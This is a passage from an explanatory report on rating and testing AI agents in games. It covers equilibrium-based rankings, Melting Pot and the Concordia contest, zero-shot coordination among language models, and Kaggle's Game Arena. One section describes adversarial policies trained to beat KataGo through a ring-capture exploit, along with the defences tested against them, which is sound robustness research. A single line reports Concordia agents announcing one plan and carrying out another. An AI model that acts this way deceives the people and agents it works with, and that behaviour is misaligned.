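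A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by always choosing that model while the other two players kept to their equilibrium choices. The best models score 0 and the rest score less.

Games with three players can have several different equilibria, just as driving on the left and driving on the right are both stable conventions. Liu and colleagues need a rule that always selects the same one. They begin with players who choose almost at random, gradually make their choices more precise, and follow the path to a single equilibrium. With ordinary randomness, a prompt that appears ten times would start with ten times the weight of one that appears once, so they developed a measure of entropy that treats options with the same payoffs as one.

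They tested the method on 500 difficult prompts and 17 language models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The ranking was initially close to Elo's, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top-ranked model, did badly. After 250 copies, Gemini's Elo rank had fallen sharply, but its equilibrium rank was still first after 500 copies. The guarantee holds only for exact copies, but with near-copies the rankings worsened gradually.

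Chatbot Arena lets anyone submit a prompt as often as they like, so protection against repeated prompts would be useful there, though it would not prevent developers from testing many private variants and publishing the luckiest. The method requires eight judgements for each prompt and pair of models, which comes to more than half a million even for this small field. Liu and colleagues also warn that a Gemini judge may favour Gemini's answers, so the test is better evidence about copied prompts than about which model was best.

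*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to select one equilibrium. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which a coordinator draws a combination of choices for all the players and no player would do better on average by committing to a fixed choice instead. The method finds an equilibrium that makes the most tempting switch to a fixed choice as unattractive as possible. It then fixes the ratings this determines and repeats the process for the remaining options. Several equilibria may give the same ratings, but the ratings are unique and clone-invariant for any number of players.

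Marris and colleagues applied this to 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place. Each did especially well on a different task, such as generating code for Claude and summarising for Gemini. The tie reasonably describes four models with different strengths, but a customer choosing one still needs to decide which tasks matter.

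### The cost of equilibrium weights

A small change in the data can sharply alter an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues show this by varying the strength of the ladder relative to the cycle. When the ladder is about half as strong, A beats B and B beats C about 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If A wins 49.5% of its matches against C, the three agents form a cycle and all score 0. If A wins 50.5%, it beats both others and receives all the weight. B then scores −1.51 and drops from a tie for first to a clear last place, although only the win rate between A and C has changed, by one point. Reducing the standard error of that win rate to even half a point would take 10,000 matches. The plain averages of A and C would each change by only 0.02, and B would stay second.

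Balduzzi and colleagues do prove a weaker kind of stability. A team that is unbeatable according to slightly inaccurate data is still nearly unbeatable in reality. This reassures anyone who wants to field a team, but it does not help with publishing a ranking.

One remedy is to smooth the equilibrium. In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to the game that discourages extreme weights, so there is only one equilibrium and it changes gradually with the data. They train one model to estimate the equilibrium for any context, such as a type of prompt or group of users, instead of solving a separate game for each. The result for each context is a set of winning agents rather than a full ranking.

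However, the penalty they describe as a common choice for smoothing is the sum of the squared weights, which is smaller if an agent's weight is divided among copies. A weight of 1/3 adds 1/9 to the sum, while two weights of 1/6 add only 1/18. Copies can therefore attract extra weight, and a very strong penalty would give every entry the same weight, as a plain average does. Balduzzi and colleagues had already noted that a more stable approximation to their equilibrium was not clone-invariant.

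Equilibrium weighting can also give errors in individual tasks more influence than a plain average does. In the example with ten games, suppose the program's 0 on the tenth came from a fault in the scoring software. The fault would lower its plain average by only 0.1, but the equilibrium gives that game a third of the total weight. The task player favors tasks on which strong agents do badly, including broken ones. OpenAI found many faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, so this is a practical concern. A tester could use the weights to find such faults by inspecting the most heavily weighted tasks first.

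Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control of the weights away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer different weights. The weights also depend on which agents are included. Despite clone invariance, adding an agent that isn't a copy of an existing one can change which tasks count and how the existing agents rank.

An adversarial choice of tasks may also have little to do with how people use an agent. Marris and colleagues make this objection to Nash averaging, which judges models on the tasks that are hardest for them. Their own task player favors tasks that separate the models, which is less severe but still doesn't reflect how often people need each task. That frequency can be useful information. If 40% of the requests to a customer-service agent are about lost passwords, a method that treats them all as one request leaves out how common they are,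 which the company needs to know.

Under a voting rule called ranked pairs, each task acts as a voter that ranks the agents. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) explains that adding copies of agents does not change who wins under this rule. Repeating a task, however, adds another vote. Liu and colleagues regard this as a weakness for websites where anyone can submit prompts, but it is an advantage for a company with a reliable record of its customers' requests. Votes also discard the margins between agents, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

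### How cyclic are real contests?

This matters less if real agents can mostly be ranked from weakest to strongest. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) examined nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 players by varying how far ahead a search program looked, and added some that tried to lose. They then sorted the players into layers by repeatedly finding the equilibrium team and removing its members, with each removed team forming a layer. A large layer means that many players of similar strength beat one another in cycles.

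The layers were largest at middling skill and shrank towards the top and bottom, like a spinning top. If this holds for other agents, a single rating should be more reliable near the top of a ranking than in the middle. The evidence is not conclusive, because varying the depth of search almost guarantees that some of the sampled agents will form a clear order from weakest to strongest. Even the strongest players of the small Go game still varied somewhat in style.

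Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that full-sized Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Their proof uses players who identify one another through their opening moves and then win or resign according to a prearranged table. Nobody would build such a player for a competition, so we can infer little from this result about the agents that actually enter.

Records of human games are similar. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, analysed 4.7 million online chess games between strong players. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, they found a fully transitive order. Professional matches in the strategy game StarCraft II were less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

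But Elo doesn't always recover a transitive order when one exists. Bertrand and colleagues describe a case where player 1 narrowly beats both of the others and player 2 beats player 3 almost every time. If those win rates are 55% and 95%, player 1 wins 55% of its matches overall and player 2 wins 70%, so Elo puts player 2 first. That ranking is wrong for choosing who should play a match between players 1 and 2, but right for choosing who will win more often against an opponent drawn at random.

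For language models, the cyclic part seems to be small in aggregate. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of results, including almost 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, and rejected it every time. It also compared how well different ratings predicted the next result. On the Chatbot Arena data, Elo had an average prediction error of 0.6607 (lower is better), compared with 0.6611 for a multidimensional rating, 0.6619 for separate win rates for each pair, and 0.6931 for guessing 50% every time. With so many votes, a statistical test can detect departures from the model that are too small to matter for prediction.

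Elo also predicted better than the multidimensional rating for tennis, Scrabble and StarCraft. Tang and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, because a rating with more numbers per player needs more matches to estimate them. The multidimensional rating beat Elo for Go, by 0.6372 to 0.6443, but TrueSkill, another rating based mainly on one number per player, did better still. The card game Hearthstone was the only game where the multidimensional rating beat Elo and both of the ratings similar to Elo. The Hearthstone data cover 27 types of deck with thousands of games each. The advantage over Elo was modest, at 0.6847 against 0.6898.

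Small experiments can exaggerate cycles. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports cyclical results among language models playing five board games, and interprets them as a sign of distinct strengths. The models played only three full round-robins. If coin tosses decided every pairing among three equally good players, the results would form a cycle one time in four. A tester needs enough repeated matches to rule out chance before giving up on a single rating.

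### When a plain average is better

A plain average is the better choice when the tasks or opponents are a fair sample of what the agent will meet, or when the user can supply realistic weights. A company that knows what its customers ask wants the agent with the best expected result on those requests, and weighting by an equilibrium would discard that knowledge in favor of a worst case. An average is also more stable when data are scarce. For contests, Tang and colleagues prove that if opponents are drawn uniformly, Elo eventually gives the same order as the average win rate, and the win rate is easier to explain. When schedules are uneven, as in Chatbot Arena, where the best models appear more often, Elo can rank agents wrongly even if they have a consistent order of strength.

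Equilibrium weights make more sense when somebody will look for an agent's weaknesses. A poker program's opponents can study its play before choosing their strategies, and fraudsters can repeat whichever trick gets past a fraud detector. In such cases, an agent's average performance against past opponents may be a poor forecast of its future performance.

Some users are in between because they want to protect the interests of a few groups but have no reliable weights for them. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf et al., 2026) divides Chatbot Arena's votes by the language of the prompt, then chooses a mix of models that does as well as possible for the language it serves worst. The mix gave the worst-served group a higher guaranteed win rate than an equilibrium calculated from all the votes together. Because the mix is a set of probabilities for using each model, it suits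 a service that can send requests to several models better than a customer who must choose one.

If duplicated tasks are the only concern, a tester can often average similar tasks together first instead of computing an equilibrium. In the earlier example with four tasks, combining the third task with its variation gives overall means of 86.2 for agent A, 84.8 for B and 83.8 for C, which restores the original order. Somebody has to judge which tasks are similar, but others can inspect and dispute that judgement.

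## How are agents tested with opponents and partners they have not met?

Even a careful rating covers only an agent's results against the opponents it played. To find out how the agent will do with others, testers need opponents or partners it has never met. They can keep a group of co-players hidden from developers until the test, pair agents that learned separately, or train an opponent solely to beat that agent.

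### Familiar and unfamiliar opponents

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, measured how much an agent's performance can drop when its opponents change. They compared three methods of automatically improving programs that play maritime capture-the-flag, a game in which two teams of three vessels try to take each other's flag. Each method started from the same four handwritten programs and had a language model rewrite the code over 400 rounds. The researchers then tested the resulting programs against five familiar opponents, which had been available during this process, and five held-out ones, with 20 games per opponent. The table gives average win rates over three runs. Three of the win rates against familiar opponents were calculated from the published overall win rates.

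| Method | Language model | Familiar opponents | Unfamiliar opponents | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% | 12.6 |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% | 43.8 |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% | 37.6 |
| FAMOU | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% | 24.6 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% | 18.8 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% | 19.0 |

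With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve would rank above FAMOU on a leaderboard of familiar opponents, but it won only about half as often against unfamiliar ones as against familiar ones. Harder opponents probably don't explain the drop, because the study roughly estimated that the unfamiliar programs were slightly weaker on average. The drop looks like overfitting to the familiar opponents.

Unlike its rivals, FAMOU adds each new champion to the pool of opponents, gives extra weight to the opponent it does worst against, and retests promising programs over 20 games per opponent instead of three. Three-game scores had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with longer tests, so selection without the retest was mostly luck.

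It is less clear which of these features helps against strangers. When Li and colleagues removed each feature in turn, the overall score fell most without the retest. The effect of the changing pool was not statistically clear, and each check was run only once. With Gemini, FAMOU lost more points against strangers than either rival did, although it still won the most games. FAMOU also used more computation than the other methods, and several of the researchers work on the Baidu team that develops it. The best outside evidence for FAMOU comes from the 2026 capture-the-flag competition, where its program finished first in the round-robin on real hardware and third in simulation.

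### Melting Pot

In capture-the-flag, all the opponents are strangers, but many settings mix familiar and unfamiliar participants in varying proportions. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a self-driving car company. Its cars may be a small minority on the road or, if they sell well, most of the traffic, and they have to cope in both cases.

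Melting Pot is a set of simulated games that DeepMind built to test for this. The researchers call the agents under test the focal population and the strangers the background population. They call the game itself, with its map and rules, the substrate. A test scenario is then

substrate + background population = scenario.

Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents do not meet the background population until the test. The score is the average reward of the focal agents alone. Since the agents already know the game, a poor score suggests that they have trouble with unfamiliar co-players rather than with the task. Melting Pot changes only the co-players in V(agent; co-players, task, context).

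In resident mode, the focal agents are in the majority, which tests whether they can still work together in their usual way when a few outsiders are present. In visitor mode, they are in the minority and have to fit in with the conventions of others. Resident mode resembles resisting invasion in an evolving population, and visitor mode resembles invading one. Another mode, universalization, fills every place with copies of one agent to test what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

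The game Clean Up shows how these modes expose different faults. Players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. Suppose one of five trained agents always cleans and the other four always pick. They do well together. But Melting Pot draws its focal agents independently, so five draws would include no cleaner about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Universalization would expose the problem immediately, because a group of copies of one picker would soon have no berries.

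Creating a new game for a test takes about as much work as designing a small computer game. Training a new group of strangers for an existing game takes much less work and still produces a new test, because every change in the co-players gives the focal agents a different problem. The first version of Melting Pot had more than 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to over 250 scenarios in more than 50 substrates.

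In results from the first version, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust to strangers than agents trained to maximise their own, plausibly because an agent whose partners all share its aim never has to learn to protect itself. These agents were neural networks that learned each game from scratch, so their scores are weak evidence about today's language-model agents.

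The main score also leaves out how the background population fares, so a focal population could score well by taking everything from it. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the background population's reward too, as a sign of how agents might affect the people around them.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that applied Melting Pot's design to language-model agents. It took place in late 2024, and 25 teams submitted final agents. All teams used the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they competed only on their scaffolds.

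The agents played characters in text-based stories. A further program, the Game Master, decided what happened when a character tried to do something. There were five substrates:

- Friends choose a pub together, although they prefer different ones and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.
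- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with time to talk before each decision.

In all of these, an agent could usually do well only by finding a deal or plan that also helped others. Teams could practise on public scenarios for two months. The organisers then tested the final agents in both resident and visitor modes on 14 held-out scenarios, which had new times, places, numbers of players and background characters.

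The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst theoretically possible result in each scenario) to 1 (the best). Results varied widely, and the average approached 0.9 in one scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Several teams reported that their agents had scored markedly higher on the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues think this may be overfitting, but they do not report a measured difference between the practice and test scores. Participants also described agents that announced one plan and then carried out another.

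Before the contest, the organisers labelled the scenarios with the skills they seemed to require. Agents' expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The effects of these skills are difficult to separate from the effects of the substrates they appeared in. For example, haggling is the only one of the five substrates without the persuasion label, so the estimated effect of persuasion may partly reflect how easy haggling was.

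The co-players changed again in a final round, where the top five agents and the baseline played with one another. The previous round's Elo leader, in2ai_megamind, came last by Elo, behind even the baseline. The winner was taehun_cgcal, which had placed fourth in the previous round. Its developers had designed it to look for common ground among the other agents while still pursuing its own profit.

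The rank correlation between the two rounds was −0.14 for these six agents. However, the top five had been within 26 Elo points of each other, which gives the first only a 54% chance of beating the fifth, so their original order meant little. Three voting methods also ranked in2ai_megamind fourth in the final instead of last. The result is only weak evidence that meeting stronger partners overturns a ranking. The low average score is also out of date, since the best current models are far more capable than Gemma 2.

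### Private conventions and cross-play

In cooperative games, where all players want the same outcome, agents usually learn by self-play, in which copies of an agent practise with one another. The copies can settle on an arbitrary convention that works perfectly among themselves but that new partners don't know.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game of ten levers to show how agents that coordinate well with their training partners can fail with new ones. Two players each choose a lever without communicating. They score 1 point if they match on any of nine levers, and 0.9 if they match on the tenth. Agents that train together soon agree on one of the nine and score 1. Two agents from separate training runs have probably settled on different levers, and they match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would do better if both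 chose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner from the first move, without practising together or agreeing on a plan. To train for it, Hu and colleagues proposed "other-play", which randomly relabels whatever parts of the game are interchangeable. If J is the pair's expected reward, self-play looks for the strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximise J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

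the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ.

In the lever game, relabelling can turn the partner's choice of a 1-point lever into any of the nine 1-point levers, so always choosing the same one scores 1/9 on average. Relabelling never changes the 0.9-point lever, so an agent trained with other-play chooses it.

The card game Hanabi has much richer conventions. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number. Together they try to build five stacks of cards, for a maximum of 25 points. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a convention that self-play can produce, in which the hint "blue" tells a partner to play the leftmost card. A partner who learned elsewhere will take the hint as information about blue cards.

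Cross-play exposes such conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs. The difference between their scores together and their scores with their own training partners shows how much they depend on private arrangements. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports these average scores for three-player Hanabi, where the clone is a program trained to imitate human players:

| Training method | With its own copies | With separately trained agents | With a clone of human players |
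|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, basic level | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

Other-play scores highest in self-play, but off-belief learning scores highest in both tests with unfamiliar partners. The basic version of off-belief learning avoids conventions, which lowers its score with its own copies by about 3.5 points, but it loses almost nothing when paired with separately trained partners of the same type. Other-play lost 6.6 points in this cross-play test, even though it is designed to prevent such losses, because relabelling interchangeable colours cannot remove every arbitrary convention. Both methods scored much lower with the human clone, so success with separately trained agents of the same type doesn't guarantee success with a different type of player.

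Language models might coordinate better, since they have all learned from human writing. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine simple problems, including a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob by switching a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

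Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability q, signalling earns

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10,

which is more than 5 only if q exceeds 75%. Nothing in the game links the light to either animal, so strangers have no reason to expect more than 50%, which gives an average of 0.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean a cat, so it coordinated well with its own copies. GPT-5.2 took the same signal to mean a dog. In one game between them, Gemini wrote that its choice was arbitrary but made it anyway, while GPT-5.2 called the opposite reading the natural one. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed, a problem that testing Gemini only with its own copies would have missed.

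Several models lacked even a private convention. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched the light on for both animals, so Bob learned nothing from the signal. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%. In the other games, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Renaming the signals "red" and "blue" also changed how often some models played safe, although the payoffs were the same.

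More capable models were not reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B found the safe solution, but the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Extra reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues had more success by giving all the models the same written principles for working with strangers. In Cat and Dog, the models consistently took the safe 5 points. The principles would help in practice only if competing developers adopted the same text. The scores for each pair of models also came from just ten games.

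Evidence from Hanabi is more encouraging. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini player and the rest o4-mini scored between the two, without the collapse in score typical of agents trained by self-play. The paper presents this result as preliminary. Both models scored far below the maximum of 25, so they may have relied on few private conventions that a new partner wouldn't know. Hanabi hints also have a literal meaning that models can fall back on, unlike the light in Cat and Dog.

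### Searching for the worst opponent

Held-out opponents and cross-play partners show how an agent does with some strangers. An agent that faces deliberate attacks also needs a test against the stranger who can do it the most harm. Game theorists measure this by exploitability. In a contest between two players where one's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a strategy π is

max over b of u(b, π) − v,

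where u(b, π) is what an opponent playing strategy b earns on average against π, and v is what that opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game to an opponent who always plays paper, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. Against opponents who mix all three moves evenly, the player breaks even, so the average result against them would not reveal the weakness.

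Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to calculate exploitability exactly. Researchers can only train an attacker and treat its success as a lower bound on exploitability. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) used this method to test KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and much stronger than any human.

The researchers trained their attacker by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. The attacker could query the copy's neural network for the move it would consider in any position, but had no access to the network's internals. Because an untrained attacker would lose every game, the researchers started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

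The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too early under the scoring rules for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained again, the resulting attacker used a more serious method, luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

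This attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a level at which KataGo is already superhuman. Visits count the steps of look-ahead in the program's search. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attacker is a weak Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues found that games become more transitive at the highest skill levels, so a cycle that includes a superhuman program is unexpected given their finding.

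KataGo's high rating did not reveal this weakness because its ordinary opponents did not play this way. Trying to surround a ring like this is a poor plan against anyone who notices it, so strong players had little reason to try. KataGo's training opponents were copies of itself, which had the same weakness. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the enthusiasts and professionals who had used the program since 2019 had discovered it. Even if a few people had, KataGo's overall win rate would barely have changed. If KataGo wins 99% of ordinary games and 3% of games against the attack, but meets the attack only once in 1,000 games, its overall win rate falls by less than 0.1 percentage points.

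However, once someone has found the attack, others can learn it and use it against more programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help. The automated attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other strong programs that it had never trained against, but people have since used the method to beat several others.

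### Testing a defence against a new attack

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture. The table shows how often attackers won.

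| Defence | Known attacks | New or retrained attacker, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

All three defences would have looked successful if the researchers had tested only known attacks. Most of the figures for known attacks come from games where the defender searched less, which, if anything, should have helped the attacker.

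The defences made attacks more difficult. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker from an early starting point, using less than 5% of the defender's computation. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the project by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a similar pattern for KataGo's December 2023 version. One new attacker beat it 65% of the time at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones.

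Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the blind spot, because a program with a different architecture had it too. An agent that meets only opponents with its own habits may never see positions where those habits fail. Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training defenders to stop known ones, so finding attacks with less computation could make this kind of defence more effective.

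*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for situations that an agent handles badly without training an attacker. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attack and defence programs for driving and humanoid robots took turns adapting over eight generations. New attacks defeated earlier defences, and some still worked after the defenders adapted, but the study had only one run per type of robot.

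Searching for the worst case makes less sense in cooperative games. The worst possible Hanabi partner would deliberately ruin every game, and no agent could do much about it. The tester has to restrict the search to partners who are trying to help, and so must decide what counts as trying.

### Who chooses the strangers?

The choice of co-players affects the result of every test with held-out co-players. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) uses two purpose-built test partners: Rank Bot, which relies mainly on hints about numbers, and Color Bot, which relies on hints about colours. Ordinary training rarely produced a partner like Color Bot, so the researchers gave it a bonus of 0.25 points for each colour hint. An agent that prefers number hints will look more adaptable if the tester uses only Rank Bot. Using both makes the test fairer, but it still covers only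 two styles of play.

Brunswik's criticism of studies with many judges and few faces also applies here. Li and colleagues ran 20 games against each of five unfamiliar opponents, which measures the results against those five fairly well, but five is a small sample of opponents. All five, like the familiar opponents, were programs with handwritten rules, so the test shows little about opponents that learn or change their plans during a match.

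Testing with other developers' agents, as in Concordia's final round, reduces the organisers' influence. But agents entered in the same contest may be similar, especially if they all use the same model. An agent's future co-players may also include people, who are slower and more expensive to recruit than agents.

For this reason, researchers increasingly replace people with clones trained on records of human play, according to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026). A clone can play thousands of games, and every agent can be tested with the same one, which makes comparisons fair. In the Hanabi results above, the same method scored higher with both the clone and the separately trained agents, but its lead was about 3 points with the agents and less than 1 with the clone.

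Tests with people sometimes produce findings that results among AI agents alone would not have predicted. *The Convention Gap* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which people preferred Hanabi partners that followed handwritten rules to partners trained by reinforcement learning, although the two kinds of partner scored similarly. It also cites a 2019 study of Overcooked, a game about sharing a kitchen, in which agents trained by self-play failed with human partners.

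A clone also repeats what people did in the past, but people learn from the agent they are playing. A clone trained on human Go games from before 2022 would probably never have tried the ring attack. The expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned it by studying the attacker's games.

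## What do running competitions between AI agents show?

Held-out opponents are no longer held out once developers have seen them. The organisers of a running competition can regularly add new agents so that entrants keep meeting unfamiliar opponents. Google DeepMind and the data-science website Kaggle run one such competition, Game Arena. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods and reports results up to November 2026 for 39 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, which is therefore both an organiser and a competitor.

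The models play ten games. Five are board games in which both players see the whole board (chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action). Three are two-player games with hidden information (poker, a bargaining game, and Dark Hex, where players cannot see each other's stones). The other two are team games. Each team consists of two copies of the same model, so these games do not test how well a model works with unfamiliar partners.

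### Choosing matches by uncertainty

A full programme would be expensive because 39 models form 741 pairs, and a single poker match lasts 100 hands. Game Arena therefore spends most of its matches on pairs whose order is still in doubt. For each game, its scheduling software fits Bradley-Terry ratings to the results so far and calculates its confidence in the order of each pair:

q = Φ(|d| / s),

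where d is the difference between the two ratings, s is the standard error of that difference and Φ is the normal distribution function. A q of 0.5 means that the order is unknown, and a q near 1 means that it is almost certain.

Each pair starts with a target of T matches in each seating order. The target stays at T until q passes 0.95, and then falls to

T × (1 − x³), where x = (q − 0.95) / 0.05,

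rounded down. In poker, T is 100, so a confidence of 0.98 gives x = 0.6 and a target of 78 matches. At 0.99 the target is 48. If later results make the order less certain, the target rises again. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other played 95.6% of their maximum number of matches, compared with 15.5% for pairs at least 500 points apart.

The models played 147,015 matches, which cost $1.438 million. If every scheduled pair had played its maximum number of matches, there would have been 384,200 matches, costing $3.807 million. But the organisers set those maximums by judgement, and lower ones would have made the saving look smaller.

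An earlier chess tournament allows a stricter comparison because its 18 models had played all 6,120 possible games. Plomecka and colleagues replayed it with the scheduler, which stopped after an average of 1,462 games and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly did so for 97.9% of pairs. Most of the benefit came from close pairs, where the scheduler matched the full tournament's order 75% of the time, compared with 61% for even spreading. The scheduler was no better than even spreading at identifying the winner. The top two models were only 6.7 points apart, and the scheduler put the runner-up first in 77.5% of the replays.

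### Combining the games

Game Arena also publishes one overall rating per model. It has results from 29,932 poker matches and 8,838 chess matches, so pooling all results unweighted would give poker more than three times the weight of chess. Game Arena therefore weights each match by 1/N, where N is the number of matches in that game, so that every game counts equally.

Because the official rating weights every game equally and half the games are board games with no hidden information, skill at that kind of game makes up about half of the rating. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the results, including equal weights for each category of game. The resulting rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.92 to 0.95 with the official one, and at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five. The top places therefore don't depend much on the weights, as long as the games stay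 the same.

### Keeping the scale steady as models enter

A Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between ratings, so the organisers have to choose a fixed point. In the first release, with 23 models, they set the weakest model's rating to zero. Doing the same in November would have made GPT-5.2 appear to fall from 164 to 99, only because November's weakest entry was stronger than the first release's. Instead, they held constant the average rating of 15 models whose entries had not changed. On that scale, GPT-5.2 rose slightly, to 177.

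This anchoring fixes the group's average rating, but individual ratings can still change. GPT-5.5 lost 27 points without any change to the model, presumably because it did worse against the new field of opponents than its old rating implied.

Only two of the 105 pairs among the 15 unchanged models swapped order between the two rankings, and no model moved by more than one place. However, about 93% of the matches among these models were carried over from the first release. The result shows that adding new opponents barely changed the order of these models, but it is weaker evidence that a fresh set of matches would give the same order.

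Changing the scaffold had a larger effect. The organisers retested the other eight original models with upgraded scaffold software, and each gained between 21 and 101 points. Across all 23 original names, 34 of 253 pairs swapped order, and one model moved eight places.

### What the overall rating hides

In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost identical overall ratings (247.0 and 243.3) but very different results in individual games. The table gives their ranks in November and the results of their matches against each other.

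| Game | Opus 5 rank | Sol rank | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 6 | 27 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four in a Row | 6 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Dots and Boxes | 7 | 18 | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action | 6 | 11 | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Chess | 26 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Dark Hex | 9 | 8 | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game (team game) | 14 | 12 | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Poker | 6 | 2 | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 30 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

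Opus 5 was stronger at every board game except chess, while Sol was stronger at poker and bargaining. Only ten of their bargaining matches had a winner, so the ranks, which use results against all opponents, are better evidence for that game. The near-tie in their overall ratings did not last either. By November, Sol's rating had fallen to 221.8, while Opus 5's was 248.2.

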